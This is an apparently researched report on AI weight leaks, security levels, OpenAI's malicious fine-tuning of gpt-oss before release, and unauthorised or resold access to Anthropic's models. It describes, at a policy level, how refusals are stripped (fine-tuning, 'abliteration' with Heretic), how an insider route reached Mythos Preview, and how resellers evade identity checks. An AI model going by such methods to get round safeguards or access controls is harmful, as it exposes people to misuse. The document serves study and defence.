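Meta continued to publish model weights for almost two years. In a letter to the US Copyright Office, Meta (2024) described releasing both Llama 2 and Llama 3 publicly under its own licence. Llama 4 followed in April 2025, but Meta never released the largest version it had announced, Behemoth. Meta had done the most to make published weights normal in the United States, but in April 2026 it returned to hosted access for its main model, replacing Llama in its chatbots with Muse Spark, a new model that people use through Meta's own services.

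### Miqu: a customer's employee

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, had become known for publishing weights, starting with the small model Mistral 7B that September, but it reserved its stronger models for paying customers. On 28 January 2024 a user named "Miqu Dev" posted files for an unknown 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan. People who tried the model found it unusually good and noticed it answered much like Mistral's hosted models. Some guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised".

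Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed most of this on X. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so that it would quickly have something for its first customers, and had finished the main part of the training on the day it released Mistral 7B.

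Mistral's leaked model was built on Llama 2, the successor to the leaked LLaMA. Without Llama 2's published weights, Mistral would have had to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch before it had one of that size that could be given to customers or leaked.

Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster might consider giving credit, and made no threats. He had little reason to worry, since the model was several months old and Mistral released a better one, Mistral Large, at the end of February. Compression had also slightly degraded the leaked copy, but users converted it back into a format suitable for fine-tuning and were soon combining it with other models. They could do this without recovering the lost precision.

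Mistral's customers presumably had contracts, and an employee of a paying customer is much easier to identify and punish than an anonymous applicant. But the company's control over the file still depended on the behaviour of everyone who worked for its customers. The same problem arises with hosted models. After outsiders got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people had probably had access, though in that case the weights did not leak.

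### Why nobody could recall the files

A torrent has no central copy to delete. A company can pursue websites that list the torrent or that host a separate copy of the weights, but people who already have the weights can post them again.

NovelAI still tried to have the leaked files taken down. Hugging Face's public *takedown-notices* collection includes one from the company dated 22 November 2022. The company complained to GitHub eight days later, more than seven weeks after the break-in. Anlatan wrote that it had now caught the same user twice. The user's repository contained some of Anlatan's code and linked to the leaked files, in a version adapted for computers with little memory. The company also listed 23 copies of the repository made by other users. GitHub gave the owners a chance to make changes before disabling anything.

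Meta moved faster, sending takedown requests to Hugging Face on 6 March, three days after the leak. Hugging Face complied. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice for llama-dl, a small program by the AI researcher Shawn Presser. According to Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), llama-dl's page and most of its copies infringed the company's rights in LLaMA. GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 repositories the next day. But llama-dl only downloaded the weights from a source outside GitHub, which GitHub could not take down.

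GitHub later restored the material that Meta had asked it to remove. Under American law, a user can answer a takedown notice with a counter-notice, and the website may restore the material unless the complainant goes to court within about two weeks. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, says the user argued that the content did not qualify for copyright protection. Meta appears to have taken no further action.

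The user had a serious argument, because American copyright protects works by human authors, and a computer produces the weights by adjusting billions of numbers automatically. A developer can reply that people chose the data and designed the training. Meta did not sue, so no court had to decide. Meta may have been happy to leave it that way, since it had trained its model on a collection of pirated books and was in an awkward position to accuse others of copying.

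Even an undisputed copyright would help only against people who fear lawsuits or who rely on a website whose owners do. A company with assets to lose will avoid leaked weights, but the groups that controlled release is mainly meant to stop are the least likely to be deterred by legal threats.

Mistral had watermarked the model that leaked. A developer can do this by making small changes to the weights, or to how the model responds to particular inputs, so that a copy can later be recognised. If each customer's copy has a slightly different mark, the developer can tell which customer a leaked file came from. That can deter people who expect to be caught, and may well deter them better than a copyright notice. But a marked copy runs as well as an unmarked one, and further training or compression can damage the mark. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the employee.

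Hobbyists also make new image models by averaging the weights of several old ones. Users widely believed that Anything V3, a popular anime model of late 2022, contained a good deal of NovelAI's leaked model. After a few rounds of averaging, it is hard to say which models a recall would apply to.

### RAND's security levels

Nobody can retrieve leaked weights, so a developer that wants to keep its weights private has to protect them beforehand. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND. They identified 38 ways attackers might get at a model's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into buildings, and argued that no single measure covers them all. They also set out five security levels (SL), each defined by the most capable attacker it should probably stop.

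| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state intelligence agencies | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
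| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels mostly require what any careful company does, such as strong logins and prompt software updates. To reach SL3, a developer has to keep the weights in a few closely guarded places, reduce the number of employees who can access them, and prepare for one of those employees trying to steal them. The higher levels also require specialised hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while the model is running, and strict isolation from other networks. Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from governments.

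Of the three leaks, only NovelAI's break-in fits this scale neatly. LLaMA would still have leaked if Meta had had SL5 security in its own data centres, because the company sent the weights to people whose computers it did not control. Mistral likewise gave its weights to a customer whose computers it did not control. Weights are only as safe as the least secure copy, so a developer that shares them with selected outsiders has to extend its security to those outsiders or accept that other people will eventually get the weights too.

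Leading developers are vague about how their security measures up, understandably, since a detailed account would help attackers. Anthropic has been among the more specific. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard called ASL-3, meant to stop criminal groups and most corporate spies from stealing weights. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to the systems handling the weights, and attacks by states that single out the company. Its requirements for insiders are weaker than those of RAND's SL3. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view of SL5 as an example of a standard that one company could not meet alone.

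Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for those that could greatly accelerate AI research. Recommending these levels does not mean Google has reached them. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lists types of security controls without giving a RAND level. Outsiders have to rely on a company's own claims about whether a criminal syndicate could steal its best model.

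How long a model's weights need protection depends on how quickly others can catch up. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model of a given ability halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13. At the central figure, training an equivalent model three years later takes about a twentieth of the original computing power, so a theft matters most while a model is new. Theft also gets around one popular way of regulating AI, tracking the large computing clusters that companies need for training, because a thief needs only enough hardware to run the model. As llama.cpp showed, that hardware can be modest.

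The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of model weights. NovelAI's model is the obvious exception, but it was never at the frontier. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence about theft by spies, because both the spies and a company that discovers it has lost its most valuable asset have every reason to keep quiet.

Known cases also involve things other than model weights. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes two incidents at Anthropic. The company accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to distil Claude's abilities, and it published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, through a packaging mistake.

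## gpt-oss, 2025: testing a model before publishing its weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and their licence lets anyone use, alter and sell them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters, fits on a single data-centre processor and performs nearly as well as o4-mini, one of the company's hosted models, in mathematics, coding and tool use.

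OpenAI chose to publish the weights of gpt-oss, so it could decide what to test beforehand, unlike NovelAI, Meta and Mistral, whose weights had leaked. It had released GPT-2 in stages and watched for misuse between them. With gpt-oss, OpenAI first tried to build the most dangerous version of the model, then published the weights all at once.

Google and Meta had estimated the dangers of their open-weight models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this method is flawed because it tests the model as released, and a determined attacker will modify it.

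### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI called their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and fine-tuned the model with OpenAI's own training tools.

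The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals almost to zero with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for cyber security. The biology version practised using a web browser and answering specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. The security version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text.

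OpenAI judged the results by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had placed below High, and of the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

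| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
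| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. Their comparison therefore probably overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss, which is better than understating it. But most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and an attacker can remove refusals for less than a million dollars.

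Fine-tuning achieved much less in cyber security. According to the model card, the specialised version scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on small computer networks without help. The models mismanaged their time, misused their tools and stopped too early, and training on security puzzles did little to correct these general weaknesses. The original gpt-oss never refused any of the security tasks, so its safety training offered no protection there.

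Repeated attempts helped somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but someone inside a company's live network could not do so without being noticed.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, to critique its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data on faulty protocols and a new troubleshooting test.

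METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of these, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft.

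METR's main remaining concern was what counted as "High". The earlier model o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so o3's classification seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, in which models look for errors in protocols. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the thresholds.

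### OpenAI's argument and marginal risk

OpenAI's case for publication runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers will modify a published model, so its risk depends on what a modified version can do.
2. OpenAI's own fine-tuning shows about the most that a realistic attacker could get out of gpt-oss.
3. Even after that fine-tuning, gpt-oss stayed below High in biology and cyber security.
4. Other open-weight models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.
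5. Publishing gpt-oss would therefore add little to the risk of severe harm.

Hardly anyone disputes that attackers modify models, but it is much harder to show that OpenAI found the worst they could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that they gave the model simple tools, and that an attacker might gain something by teaching it the material OpenAI had filtered out. Their estimate also dates from 2025, and people keep inventing better software for running models, which they can use with old weights.

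The review also left out the misuse of models that others had improved for legitimate purposes, which OpenAI treated as out of scope. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the result, which an attacker could use as a starting point.

The comparison with other open models concerns *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues let analysts measure it against existing technology, closed models or another reference point. The result depends on the tools already available as much as on the model itself. A model that only repeats what is on Wikipedia, for example, adds no risk. If the alternative is to offer the same model as a hosted service, the baseline has to include the misuse that the host would fail to catch.

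Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to describe the threat, the existing risk and the current defences, then give evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked left some of this out. In their worked examples, from early 2024, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but considerable risk in the making of sexual images of real people without consent, because fine-tuned image generators had made this easy for non-experts and good defences were lacking.

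OpenAI did well to describe its attacker precisely, compare several models and list its uncertainties. But it said much less about defences, and it treated test scores as the only measure of how much a model adds to risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other factors, such as how easy a model is to run, could matter. That probably mattered here, because DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are more than five times the size of gpt-oss-120b. Even where the scores were equal, someone with a single suitable processor could run gpt-oss-120b far more easily than either of them.

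A small marginal risk doesn't settle whether to publish, either. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### The ratchet objection

If developers compare each new model only with what is already public, every leak and every rival's release makes the next model look safer without making it any safer. This happened on a small scale during OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. After SecureBio had used DeepSeek R1 as its open baseline, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI added them to its own comparison. The two newer models did well enough for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which strengthened the case for publishing it.

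Model releases that each add a small risk can together add a large one. Suppose a government decides that public AI models may add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disastrous attack. Five developers publish in turn, each accepting up to 0.3 points of added risk from its own model. Together, the five models could add as much as 1.5 points.

| Release | Added risk before | Added risk after | Increase within 0.3? | Total within 1? |
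|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth | 1.00 | 1.25 | Yes | No |

Every developer passes its own test, but the releases together exceed the government's limit. If the risk depends on the best publicly available model, releasing the fifth model first would have added 1.25 points, and its developer would have kept it private.

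Now suppose the total stands at 0.5 and a developer withholds a model because it would raise the total to 1.0, an increase of 0.5. A rival's weights then leak and raise the total to 0.8. The unpublished model would now add only 0.2, so it passes.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several percentage points wide, so each model in a series could be slightly more dangerous than the last without any single comparison showing a clear difference.

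Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's High level served as an absolute limit for gpt-oss. The framework by Tse and colleagues also sets fixed "red lines", and calls for more cautious limits on open-weight models because a publisher has few safeguards left after release. Their co-author Z.ai publishes its own leading models, so a commercial preference for hosted access can't explain this advice.

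The usual reply is that an absolute limit restrains only the developers who obey it. If another developer is about to publish an equivalent model, a careful developer that withholds its own prevents very little harm, and its users lose the benefits. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on improving cyber security.

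This reply is strong when an equivalent model is already public, but weaker when developers only expect one, because companies that cite one another's future releases can bring about what they predict. The first developer to cross a limit has no equivalent model to cite. If it waits, defenders gain at least the time until somebody else catches up.

The cyber abilities of open-weight models have risen quickly since gpt-oss failed its simulated attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, found that this open-weight model matched the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model only four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a similar gap, with leading open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through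 most of 2025.

In August 2026 Z.ai decided that GLM-5.3, the next version, was good enough at hacking to justify a delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. Two weeks allows some testing but is hardly long enough to repair the world's software. Any developer that now measures its model against GLM-5.3 uses a far higher baseline than OpenAI did.

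### What developers can build into the weights

Publishers would have an easier choice if they could leave dangerous knowledge out of an otherwise capable model. They can filter the training data or train the finished model to resist tampering.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wanted the models to know ordinary biology but not material relevant to biological weapons. To measure this safely, they used expert-written questions on related but harmless topics.

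A program first searched every training document for words from a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of the documents passed without further review. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, could then review the rest and select which to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second check and dropped every flagged document, including many harmless ones. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

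The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but on the biothreat questions they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models largely resisted the attack, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

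That is a large improvement but not a high barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get. The expert-made dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its creators more than $200,000.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models performed well. A model with a web browser can find such passages, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model's help may be limited where the information is that easy to find.

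OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss too, and had cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two did about equally well in biology.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that success depends on how a developer filters. They also complain that developers publish too little about their filters to allow a proper comparison. Half of a dataset may be enough for a model to learn from. gpt-oss-120b is also about 17 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody yet knows whether larger models need stricter filters.

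Filtering seems best suited to specialised scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that it does not durably prevent toxic language or make models refuse harmful requests, behaviours that depend little on precise knowledge. Filtering is also awkward for cyber security, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

*Tamper-resistant training* is meant to make harmful knowledge hard to recover from a model that has already learned it. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, it stopped models from using dangerous passages in their prompts, which filtering could not do. But fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid it.

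The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that people can undo current methods of this kind in minutes with only dozens of training examples. This is probably because later training mostly hides what a model knows without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues got better results by combining circuit breaking with filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passage.

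### After publication

gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote about it in 2026. OpenAI can't see what people do with those copies, and many users of open-weight models remove the refusals.

People who want to remove a model's refusals no longer need anything like OpenAI's reinforcement learning. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Disabling that part made models much more likely to answer. Users call the procedure "abliteration", and a tool called Heretic does it for people who don't know how it works.

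Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. Because this figure is based on tags, it can include many variants of the same model and miss altered models without such a tag. It also doesn't measure how many people used the models for harm. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says the procedure merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

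Abliteration removes a model's refusals but does not add knowledge or skill, so the danger depends on what the original model could do. OpenAI's tests give at least a rough measure of that for gpt-oss. GLM-5.3 is more worrying. In September 2026 Anthropic found that the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

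Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model that refuses nothing isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same maker was still there in November, as were other people's models with similar descriptions. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it removed one model and left the others. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering ready-made versions to everyone.

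## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: limited access and unauthorised users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, which was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic did not plan to offer it to the public. OpenAI had judged gpt-oss safe enough to publish, but Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous even for ordinary hosted access. Its Project Glasswing programme let about 50 organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. A few unauthorised people also began using the model on the day it was announced.

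### Why Anthropic withheld the model

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to, say, steal data or take over the machine. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. It turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of this exercise.

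Details in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) make this result somewhat less alarming. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally contains an attack. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already fixed. But Mythos Preview still beat the older models when the researchers removed those flaws.

The model's lead was smaller when it only had to find a known flaw from a description. It found 83% of 1,507 flaws in open-source software, against 67% for Opus 4.6. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the jump in exploit-writing as one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber security benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims and also found a major advance in writing exploits.

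According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Carlini and colleagues found it in a search of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. They also describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The model could therefore do expert work for non-experts, which is more worrying than only saving experts time.

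The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than from training specifically to hack, so Anthropic could not easily have left it out.

Outside testers also found limits to what Mythos Preview could do. In one early test described in the system card, it completed a simulated company-network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. But the network had no active defences, and the model failed a similar test on industrial control systems. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up from earlier ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* summarises the institute's results more cautiously, saying that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

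Anthropic chose to hold the model back, although no rule required it to. The system card states that the company's safety policy did not require the restriction, and Anthropic still rated the overall risk of catastrophe as low. The company could reverse the decision at any time.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cyber security.

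Anthropic monitored requests for signs of misuse, such as attempts to write a computer worm, but didn't block them automatically. Defenders often have to write an exploit to learn how serious a flaw is, so a filter that stopped attackers would also have stopped defenders. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on choosing who could use the model.

Through Glasswing, Anthropic tried to give these users a head start before similar models became widely available. When it announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Releasing it to everyone would have let attackers find the same flaws before they were fixed. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier bug-finding tools did, but they worry about the period before that.

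By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its first progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), shows how few of the serious flaws in those projects had reached the last stage:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
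| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Turned out to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Only 14% of the 530 had led to a patch, and a patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic pointed out that the count was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a bug, and that it had probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that volunteer maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

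Companies with paid staff did better. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. A head start is most useful to organisations that can act on it, and many of those were large companies that already had good security teams.

In early June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need such tools. About 200 had them, at most roughly one in a thousand, but this share understates the programme's reach because many of the 200 maintain software that others depend on. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

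Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners' advantage would not last long. It also decided largely on its own whose software got repaired first. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. In October it was still running the scheme itself, and it moved Glasswing's members into one of three tiers of access that security teams could apply for.

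### The unauthorised users

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported, on 21 April, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access to reach the model through an outside vendor's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisals, supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

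The group said it had not used the model for cyber security. Tom's Hardware reports that the group had asked the model only for simple things, such as help building websites. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that the company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. Nobody has reported that the group obtained the model's weights.

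The claim that the group used the model harmlessly comes from the group itself. A live demonstration proves that its members had access, but not what they had done with it for two weeks. Their account is still plausible, because people planning an attack would have had little reason to show a reporter how they got in.

Anthropic's monitoring was poorly suited to catching this group because it screened for dangerous requests, and a request for a website isn't dangerous. But the programme allowed only security work, so a series of websites was a sign that someone was using the model without authorisation. If the group kept its access until 21 April, Anthropic either failed to notice it for two weeks or noticed and failed to shut it out.

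### Reselling Claude in China

The forum group needed a contact on the inside. People in China who want Anthropic's ordinary models can simply pay a reseller.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and new users elsewhere need a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching address. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic complained that Chinese firms were getting around its rules through foreign subsidiaries. It then barred any business more than half owned by such firms. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

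In May 2026, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated for the newsletter ChinaTalk how people avoid these checks. These people use "transfer stations", servers outside China that pass a customer's requests to Anthropic as if from a legitimate account and return the answers. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. They include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies, most of whom have no plan to build a rival to Claude.

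Few people run the whole business. Some register accounts in bulk or supply foreign phone numbers, others operate the stations, and others buy access wholesale and resell it on the shopping site Taobao. To pass identity checks, sellers can use faked documents and AI-generated faces, or recruit people in poorer countries to take the checks for them. Qian's evidence for the recruiting is weaker than for the rest, and comes from informal conversations, desk research and a precedent in which traders sold iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30.

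Sellers typically charge one yuan for use that Anthropic sells for one dollar, and Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90%. They can charge so little partly because they split flat-rate subscriptions among many customers and resell unused or discounted quotas. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards. Several Chinese developers also say sellers make their real profit by recording customers' conversations and selling them, for instance as training data for other models, but Qian could not verify how common this is.

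Customers of unofficial resellers may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them in depth. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when the researchers bought access from Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers also tried to identify the model behind each of 24 services from the three resellers by its characteristic answers, and 11 did not match the advertised model.

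Such matching is probabilistic, and the test covered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek but not Claude. For Claude, the evidence is mainly complaints from customers that their model seems to have become stupider. If the pattern holds for Claude, Anthropic's geographic block keeps out more people than it appears to, because some people who think they have got around it are using a cheaper Chinese model.

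The trade in Claude access has survived Anthropic's attempts to stop it. Qian reports that sellers can replace a banned account within hours. In the autumn, six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building were selling access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) found resellers still advertising openly in November.

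Mythos Preview was much harder to resell because nobody could register for it in bulk. A seller would have needed somebody at an approved organisation or one of its contractors. Then, in early June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. Chinese social media immediately filled with posts from people who had tried it, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Fable 5's new restrictions were much harder to get around than earlier ones.

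The posts are decent evidence that people in China gained access to Fable 5, but not that anyone there bought Mythos Preview. A reseller who advertised "Mythos-class" access in June could have meant Fable 5 or been selling something cheaper under that name.

### What Anthropic could take back

Because Mythos Preview stayed on a host's servers, Anthropic could cut off the forum group and choose which approved users to keep. Meta could do neither after LLaMA leaked. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when a US export order led Anthropic to shut off newer models in June, some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview, but the European Union's cyber security agency lost it.

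A user whose account is cancelled keeps whatever the model has already produced. The single run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, although nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed. A hostile group with two weeks of access and some money could have left with exploits for unpatched flaws. Those exploits would become much less useful once people installed patches, whereas someone with the weights could go on finding new flaws for years.

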